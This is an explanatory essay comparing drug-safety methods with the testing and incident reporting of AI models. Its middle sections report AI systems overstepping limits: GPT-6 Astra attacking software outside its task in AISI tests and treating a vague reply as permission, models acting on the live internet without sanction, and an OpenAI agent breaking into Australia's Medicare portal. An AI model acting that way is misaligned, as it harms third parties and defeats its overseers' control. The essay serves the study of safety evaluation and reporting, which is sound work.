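The rule of three assumes that future users resemble the patients in the trial. Trials often exclude pregnant women, people with kidney disease and people who take several other medicines, both to protect them and to make the results easier to interpret. Suppose a drug harms one in 100 people with kidney disease and nobody else. If 5% of a million users have kidney disease, the drug will harm about 500 people. A trial that excludes these patients will find no cases, however many people it enrols.

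Short trials leave a similar gap. If a drug damages the heart only after two years of use, a six-month trial cannot detect the damage. Even if the risk is constant, 3,000 patients followed for six months provide only 1,500 patient-years of evidence. If no cases occur, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 500 per year of use, twice the bound calculated from the number of patients alone.

These gaps add to the problem of rare harms. If a company doubled the size of its trial, it would halve the upper bound on the rate of harm for patients like those enrolled, but it would learn nothing new about the kinds of patients it left out.

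### Clean test runs and large numbers of users

AI companies can run many more tests than drug companies can, but their products may also be used far more often. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without taking some forbidden action. The upper bound on the rate of that action is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model in 100 million sessions, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 forbidden actions. To lower that limit to 30, the tester would need 10 million runs without a forbidden action.

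The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not, just as repeated doses given to one patient are not independent tests of a drug. Suppose one situation in 100 in real use always triggers the behaviour, and a tester runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times. There is a 37% chance that the tester's scenarios include no such situation, and repeating them does not reduce that chance. For harms that depend on the situation, n is therefore closer to the number of scenarios (100) than to the number of runs (10,000).

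Running each scenario only once can miss harmful answers, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another model's rate rose from 1.6% to 64%.

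Errors by the software that judged the answers could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. Measuring rare behaviour requires either a judge with an error rate lower than the rate being measured or people to check the flagged cases.

### Making rare answers more common

Angell and colleagues also describe a way to measure rare answers with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10, while the original gives it one time in 10,000. The answer is a thousand times as likely in the unsafe version, so each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a case. In 500 samples, the tester would expect 50 occurrences, which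 count as 0.05 cases. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

If a model gives a harmful response about once in 10,000 samples, ordinary sampling would find none in 500 samples about 95% of the time. In tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Toxicologists do something similar when they give animals high doses and use the results to estimate the effects of low doses. They have to assume the shape of the dose-response curve, whereas an AI tester can calculate exactly how likely each answer is under both versions of the model. This calculation requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, or the estimate may miss some of them.

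The method estimates the risk for one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a company still has to test many requests to predict what will happen in use.

### Forecasting the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a set of requests and try to predict how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set. They first measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that produces no harmful answer when tried once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one.

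They then rank the requests and look at how the probability rises towards the top of the ranking. They assume that the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, a ratio of 5/6. Applying the same ratio to each further tenfold increase in requests gives about 4.17 for 10,000 requests and 3.47 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst request in 100,000 is therefore about 1 in 3,000.

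Small errors in the test become larger errors in the forecast. If the first probability had been one in 500,000 instead of one in a million, the same calculation would give about 1 in 7,000. Jones and colleagues fit their curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test, which reduces this problem, but the forecast still depends on a few requests.

They tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, the share was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it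 is.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this took little computation. However, a model could give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues criticise this reliance on hand-made substitutes. In a smaller experiment with full answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

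The forecasts also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Attackers are likely to break this assumption because they change their requests as they learn what works. The researchers made forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from a thousand to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody can check the forecasts at that scale before release.

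### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have tried to make pre-release tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and an existing ChatGPT model and removed everything after one of the user's messages. They had the new model write the next reply, used software to count misbehaviour, and compared the predicted rates with those they measured after release. Drug developers have no equivalent method because they cannot treat last year's patients again with a new medicine.

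The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of a tool. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the new method's predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those conversations.

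For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their predictions with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been in the previous model. Their method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate for 8. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but the company does not know in advance when that will be.

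The largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

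The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so it has the same weakness as a trial that excludes certain patients. It also usually covered only one new reply, although early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the predictions. The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million. The chance of missing it would be about 90%, yet 100 million conversations would contain about ten such failures.

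Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest loss given that the data are public, but they tested this version only on OpenAI's models.

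### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Two recent tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a propensity rate depends on the test conditions. AISI tested the model before release in simulated computer networks, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

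Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after AISI stated the limits more clearly in the instructions, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks. AISI said the main limitation of its results was that the model may have recognised it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

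Both results may be correct. A new drug can cause fewer side effects than an older one in most patients but more in patients with a particular illness. Suppose Sol misbehaves in one ordinary task in 500 and Astra in one in 1,000, and in a riskier kind of task each misbehaves at the rate AISI found. Astra would misbehave more often overall if more than about one task in 230 were of the riskier kind.

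In another test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. How high Astra's true rate could be depends on the number of runs. Zero cases in 50 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 6%, while zero in 5,000 would be consistent with a rate of up to only 0.06%.

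A model that fails a hard capability test may still carry out an easier attack that nobody asked for. In a later AISI test, testers told models to take over a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But Sol had completed unrequested attacks in the earlier test.

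### From behaviour to harm

A rate of misbehaviour is still not a rate of harm. To estimate the harm, an assessor can multiply three factors:

Expected number of harms = occasions × chance of the behaviour × chance of harm given the behaviour

Suppose people give a model 10 million tasks a year in which it could break into a neighbouring computer. If it tries in one task in 1,000, it will make 10,000 attempts a year. If one attempt in 50 does damage, the expected number of harmful incidents is 200 a year.

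| Factor | Where the evidence comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | Exposure assessment, such as usage counts | 10 million tasks |
| Chance of the behaviour | Propensity evaluation | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of harm given the behaviour | Capability and safeguard tests before release, incident records afterwards | 1 in 50 |

The third factor depends on whether the model can finish what it starts, whether safeguards stop it, and whether the target can defend itself. A model that becomes better at hacking can therefore cause more harm even if it attempts unrequested attacks no more often than before.

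An accident during AISI's testing provides a little evidence about this factor. AISI says that in July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. The technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes 19 instances in which models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. If the 19 instances were independent, the upper bound on the chance that such an action causes harm would be about 15%. That bound is too high to be reassuring, and it would not apply to a more capable model.

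Multiplying overall averages can also give the wrong answer, because a model may misbehave most often in the situations where misbehaviour does the most damage. Suppose a model handles 990,000 routine tasks, misbehaves in one in 10,000 of them, and does harm in 1% of those cases. It also handles 10,000 tasks with access to important systems, misbehaves in 1% of them, and does harm in 20% of those cases. The routine tasks produce about one harmful incident and the others produce 20. An assessor who averaged each factor over all million tasks before multiplying would predict only about two incidents instead of 21.

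For harms with little data, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity within broad bands, such as factors of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate. The paper adapts the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers calculate the probability of each chain of failures that could damage a reactor's core. Broad bands are sensible here because multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of the three factors could be ten times too low, the product could be a thousand times too low.

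The chance of harm given the behaviour is likely to remain the weakest of the three estimates before release. Companies can count tasks and run large numbers of propensity tests, but measuring the damage directly would mean letting an attack reach real victims, which would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

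## Collecting reports of harm after release

After a medicine is released, drug regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report illnesses it may have caused. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because nobody arranges in advance to examine the patients. It is the oldest part of pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of suspected adverse effects of medicines in use.

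### The route of one report

Suppose a woman in Spain starts taking a new arthritis drug. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow, and her doctor finds that her liver is failing. The doctor suspects the drug and can report the case to either the Spanish medicines regulator or the company that sells the drug. The doctor doesn't need to prove that the drug caused the liver failure. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

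If she tells the company, the day it hears from her counts as day 0. Liver failure is a serious reaction because it is life-threatening, so the company has 15 days to send a report to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected reactions. For a mild rash, the company would have 90 days. An employee selects the drug from a dictionary of authorised products and the reaction from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that a search for jaundice also finds patients whose doctors wrote "yellow skin". EudraVigilance then passes the report to the Spanish regulator and the World Health Organization (WHO). If the woman recovers or dies, the company sends a follow-up report on the same case.

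Other systems work in much the same way. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

| System | Who runs it | What companies must report | Doctors and patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) | The FDA, in the United States | Serious reactions missing from the drug's label, within 15 days; others in periodic reports | Voluntary |
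| Yellow Card | Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA | Serious reactions within 15 days, others within 90 | Voluntary |
| EudraVigilance | The European Medicines Agency | Serious reactions within 15 days, others within 90 | Voluntary for patients; doctors' duties vary by country |
| VigiBase | The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, for the WHO | Nothing directly; regulators pass on their reports | Through their national system |

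In 2025, EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on medicines in use, covering about 1.13 million individual cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies sent 86% of the reports and national regulators sent the rest. Only about 6% originated with European patients, and the number of these reports had fallen by 11% in a year. Depending on the deadline, companies submitted 80% to 97% of their reports on time, and national regulators submitted 71% to 86% on time.

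The reports also need cleaning. The woman's doctor, her pharmacist and a journal article may all describe the same liver failure, and an analyst who counted it three times would overestimate the problem. The agency's staff assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025 and recoded more than 84,000 drug and ingredient names.

### Finding a signal

Nobody can read 1.8 million reports closely, so regulators use statistics to choose which ones to examine. They look for a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. The raw report count is a poor guide because a widely used drug will collect more reports of almost every kind of harm.

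The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) gets around this by asking what share of a drug's reports mention a particular reaction, and comparing that with the share for all other drugs. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arthritis drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (200 / 100,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10

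Liver failure's share of reports is ten times as large for the new drug as for the other drugs, a PRR of 10. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3 to 15.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A single report of liver failure among 50 would also give a PRR of 10 but could easily be a coincidence. A widely used rule therefore requires at least three cases and a statistical test, as well as a PRR of 2 or more.

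The ratio can change even when the drug's effect on the liver stays the same. Suppose a television programme discusses a harmless rash that the arthritis drug causes, and 4,000 patients report it. Liver failure now makes up only 0.4% of the drug's 5,000 reports, so the PRR falls from 10 to 2.

Reports about other drugs can hide a signal completely. Suppose the database also contains 10,000 reports on an older drug that is well known for damaging the liver, and 2,000 of them mention liver failure. The comparison group then has 2,200 cases in 110,000 reports, or 2%, and the new drug's PRR is 1. Statisticians call this masking. An analyst can remove the older drug and recalculate, but has to know which drug to remove. Reports connected with COVID-19 raised the same concern on a much larger scale, and a working group of European regulators has studied how far they mask other signals.

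### Why the ratio is not a rate

To calculate how often a drug causes liver failure, an assessor needs to know how many people took it, and the reports don't include that number. If 10,000 people took the arthritis drug, 20 cases would be a rate of one in 500. If 10 million people took it, the rate would be one in 500,000. The PRR would be 10 in both cases, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

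The 20 cases are also probably an undercount, because doctors may not suspect the drug or may be too busy to report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with more complete records, and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. If that applied here, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. But the unreported share varies widely between studies, and doctors are more likely to report a death than a headache, so multiplying the number of reports by 17 would not give a reliable estimate.

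Publicity also changes the share of cases that doctors report. If they report 5% of cases before a newspaper story and 50% after it, the number of reports will rise tenfold without any increase in harm. Doctors will also report liver failure among people taking a drug for damaged livers, even if the drug helps them.

### How regulators assess a signal

An assessor who finds a high ratio goes back to the individual reports to check whether the patient's liver failed after she started the drug, whether it recovered when she stopped, and whether she was also drinking heavily or taking something else that harms the liver. If a patient took the drug again and had the same reaction, that is especially strong evidence that the drug caused it. The assessor also checks the original trials and the medical literature, and considers whether the drug could plausibly have this effect. If doubt remains,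 the regulator may need a controlled study or a search of medical records.

Most possible signals fail these checks. According to the European Medicines Agency, its staff reviewed 1,201 in 2025. Of these, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the others from the scientific literature. Staff closed 74% without further action and sent 33 to the agency's safety committee. National regulators supplied another 27, so the committee assessed 60.

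| Outcome of the 60 signals by the end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New information on the drug's label | 26 |
| Routine monitoring continues | 12 |
| Assessment still under way | 21 |
| Formal review of the product | 1 |

The formal review concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, after elderly people who received it had to go to hospital. Another signal concerned a misleading test result rather than a bodily injury. The cancer drug enzalutamide can interfere with a blood test for the heart drug digoxin, making the patient's digoxin level appear too high, and a doctor who believed the result might cut a dose the patient needed. This problem would be hard to anticipate, but the reporting system can find it because people may report anything they suspect.

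Comparing the 26 label changes with the 1.8 million reports may understate the reports' value, because reports accumulate over many years and 85% of the signals the committee assessed drew on EudraVigilance data. Analysis seems to matter as much as collection, and it seems to help when someone other than the manufacturer does it. Between 2018 and 2025, some companies had to monitor EudraVigilance for signals about their own products. They sent 61 separate notifications, and the regulators confirmed one. The companies may have had little left to find, since regulators were screening the same data, but the result gives little support for relying on manufacturers alone.

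### Proposals for AI

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting these methods to AI systems in healthcare. Healthcare is probably the easiest place to start, because hospital staff already monitor patients for signs that they are getting worse.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues call for a reporting system for general-purpose AI. They compared 11 American reporting systems, which cover medicines, vehicles, aircraft, computer security and AI. The one for AI, the AI Incident Database, is a voluntary project outside government that offers no formal legal protection to people who submit reports.

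Gailmard and colleagues mainly recommend that an agency start with a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that threaten safety, and require the major AI developers to report them. Businesses and ordinary users could voluntarily report a wider range of problems. The researchers fear that broad criteria would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, and they want it to revise the list as it learns. They would also use existing reporting channels where possible, so the FDA would still receive reports of faulty AI medical devices.

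The short list fits poorly with the "unknown unknowns" in the paper's title, because a list that officials write in advance will mostly catch harms they have already imagined. Drug regulators handle the volume of reports differently, accepting any suspected reaction and using its seriousness to decide how quickly a company must report it. Under the AI proposal, surprises like the digoxin test would have to come from voluntary reports, which Gailmard and colleagues say tend to be incomplete.

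A company may also keep quiet for fear of being sued. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting those who report promptly and openly from punishment, unless they were wilfully negligent. They point to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which protects pilots who report their own mistakes from losing their licences. Drug companies are treated less generously. According to Gailmard and colleagues, FAERS protects doctors who report voluntarily from civil liability, while manufacturers simply have to report. Protection makes good sense for a user or an engineer who might otherwise say nothing, but it is harder to justify for a large developer that the law could compel to report, especially if it also made it harder for victims to claim compensation.

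They also recommend public access. All 11 systems let the public see at least some data, although sometimes only summaries. Outside researchers have used FAERS to find drug interactions that regulators had missed, and they could look for missed harms in AI reports if companies' trade secrets and users' private conversations were removed first.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that such a system could start small and might not need a new agency or much new money. That may be true at first, but the work of removing duplicates from EudraVigilance suggests that the cost would grow with the number of reports.

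### Who holds the information

A regulator needs more than reports of harm. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes three kinds of information that could be monitored after an AI model's release.

| Information | Example | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Which companies have built a model into their products, and in which industries | The model's developer or the cloud company that runs it |
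| Usage | What people ask the product to do, and how often they misuse it | The company that runs the product |
| Impact and incidents | A qualified applicant whom hiring software rejected | The people affected and the organisations using the product |

The first two kinds would help supply the denominator that drug reports lack. Suppose a chatbot's users report 40 cases of dangerous advice about medicine doses. If the company's logs show two million conversations about doses, the reported rate is one in 50,000. Under-reporting would make this rate too low, but a regulator could still compare it with another chatbot's. Gailmard and colleagues also say that regulators need usage statistics to judge how serious a set of reports is.

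The data is hard to get. Companies do not want competitors to learn who their customers are, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of private conversations would threaten political freedom. As a precedent for collecting integration data, they cite Britain's statistics office, which receives anonymised payment records from card companies and publishes the totals. A regulator could ask AI companies for similar totals without reading anyone's messages.

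### What the law requires

Several governments have made some AI reporting compulsory.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
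| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

An EU code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, specifies the first deadline as two to 15 days, depending on the severity of the incident. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

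These deadlines are as short as those for drugs or shorter, but they apply to far fewer events. A drug company has to report even a single patient's rash. A "serious incident" under the EU Act involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

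### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows what such rules can miss. In June 2026, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself) to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

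The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

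Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address the public can use to report security problems. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

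| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and objected to its use of a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Drug companies, by contrast, have to report a suspicion within 15 days and send the details later, because other patients may be at risk while they investigate. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

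But a deadline only matters if the law requires the event to be reported. If Australia had copied California's law, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the breach, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. A law limited to released products would not have covered it either. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

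In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, which he said included mandatory reporting. His government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would also create a regulator with the power to impose penalties. However, the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

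A duty to report models' behaviour as well as damage would have covered the Medicare case. It could also produce an enormous number of reports, because models often depart from their instructions in small ways. Parliament could limit the duty to cases where a model enters or changes somebody else's system without permission. That would include the Medicare portal case but exclude a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief.

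### What an AI report still lacks

A drug report identifies a product that stays the same. Europe's product dictionary has more than 1.4 million entries, recording details such as the active ingredient, strength and manufacturer. A user who reports a bad answer from a chatbot may know only its brand name. The company may have changed the model, its hidden instructions or its filters since the day before, and other companies may sell the same model under different names. In the Medicare case, the brand name would have been misleading, because the agent didn't have the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A useful report would need the exact version of the model, the product it was running in, its tools and safeguards, and the time. Users can't be expected to know most of this, so the product should attach it to each report automatically.

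AI reports also need an agreed vocabulary. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", journalists wrote about a hack, and the Australian review used the term "agentic cyber incident". If 20 similar reports were split equally among four such labels, a search for any one label would find only five. With common codes, an analyst could calculate a PRR for each model. But masking might be a bigger problem than it is for drugs, because a few companies' products would probably account for most of the reports.

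The hardest part of collecting reports of harm from AI is finding someone in a position to notice it. The woman with liver failure saw a doctor who knew what she was taking. But a job applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved, and a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice may blame the illness. In the Medicare case, the portal's owner also missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

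For agents, the developer's logs are the closest thing to a doctor's examination, but only if somebody reads them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs after a different attack had been in the news. If a law's reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has no reason to look sooner and may even benefit from not looking. Lawmakers could also require developers to check their agents' logs regularly. They would need to name an office to receive the reports as well, so that the next warning doesn't wait in a public inbox.

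## Studying outcomes in whole populations

Reports can show that some people fell ill after using a product. To estimate how many of them fell ill because of it, researchers have to find out how often the same illness occurs in similar people who did not use the product. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have several ways of making this comparison.

### Ways of comparing people

In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take a drug and people who don't, and compare how many in each group fall ill. An early cohort study of rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx, used the records of more than 375,000 people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes. According to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, about 24,000 of them took rofecoxib, 152,000 took ibuprofen or a similar painkiller, and 203,000 took neither. The researchers counted hospital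 admissions for heart attacks and deaths from heart disease in each group.

The main danger in such a study is confounding, which occurs when another difference between the groups affects the result. Suppose a painkiller has no effect on the heart. Of 1,000 people who take it, 800 are old and 200 are young. Of 1,000 people who don't, 200 are old and 800 are young. If 5% of old people and 1% of young people have a heart attack, there will be 42 heart attacks among those who take the painkiller and 18 among those who don't. The drug seems to more than double the risk. The difference disappears if the researchers compare old people with old people and young with young, which they call adjusting for age. But they can only adjust for what somebody recorded, so if smokers take more painkillers and the records leave out smoking, the drug will still look dangerous.

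In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have the illness (the cases), find similar people who don't (the controls), and compare how many in each group took the drug. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used this method in 1950 to link smoking with lung cancer, then confirmed the link in a cohort of British doctors. Tempest-Walters (2025) notes in *Toward AI epidemiology* that Doll and Hill's studies found 9 to 30 times the normal risk among smokers, decades before anyone knew how smoke causes cancer at the molecular level.

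In a case-crossover study, each patient serves as their own control. If people were more likely to be taking a drug just before their heart attacks than they had been months earlier, the drug may have contributed. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so the groups should be similar even in ways nobody recorded.

| Design | What it controls for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
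| Cohort | Recorded differences, such as age | Unrecorded differences; very rare harms |
| Case-control | Recorded differences, using far fewer people when the illness is rare | Unrecorded differences; the actual rate of illness, unless the wider population is known |
| Case-crossover | Anything about a person that stays the same | Changes over time, such as growing use of a new drug |
| Randomized trial | Recorded and unrecorded differences, apart from chance | Rare or slow harms; effects on people the trial excludes |

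### The Vioxx trials

Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. To test this claim, the VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The dose of rofecoxib was 50 mg a day, twice the usual maximum for long-term use.

Stomach and bowel complications were less than half as common with rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5, according to Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*. But serious events caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks, were more common, at 1.67 per 100 patient-years against 0.70. For every 1,000 people who took rofecoxib for a year, about 24 fewer had a stomach or bowel complication and about 10 more had a serious event caused by a clot.

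The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected people's hearts. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 58% of these events to explain the whole difference. The trial also excluded people with severe, active heart disease and prohibited low-dose aspirin, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people who had had growths in the bowel, to test whether the drug could prevent new ones. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events among people who took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 26 among those who took the placebo. The rate was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib, and because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on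 30 September 2004.

The difference in APPROVe became statistically significant only after 18 months. A trial of this size has too few events in its early months to reveal a difference, so the delay does not show that the drug is safe during that period.

### The study of insured patients

While Merck was running APPROVe, an FDA scientist, David Graham, was studying patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, started with about 1.4 million Californians who had received a prescription for rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 who had gone to hospital with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, and matched each with up to four others of the same age, sex and region who had not. Epidemiologists call this a nested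 case-control study because the cases and controls come from one known cohort.

The researchers then checked which painkiller each person was taking on the date of the heart attack. They compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, its closest competitor.

| Taking the drug at the time | Cases | Controls | Cases per 100 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 68 | 196 | 35 |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 26 |

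The risk appeared to be about 1.35 times as high with rofecoxib (35 divided by 26). After adjustment for earlier heart trouble and other medicines, the ratio was 1.59, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.32. It rose because the celecoxib users already had more heart disease, which had hidden part of rofecoxib's harm. Confounding can also make harm appear where there is none, as in the example of old and young patients.

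For rofecoxib doses above 25 mg a day, the ratio was 3.58, but only ten cases and eight controls took that much. Naproxen users had slightly more heart attacks than people who had stopped taking painkillers, which counts against Merck's explanation that naproxen had protected the heart in the VIGOR trial.

Kaiser's records did not reliably show who smoked or took low-dose aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a sample of the controls. Among the 817 who answered, smoking and aspirin use did not clearly differ between users of different painkillers. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

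### How many people did Vioxx harm?

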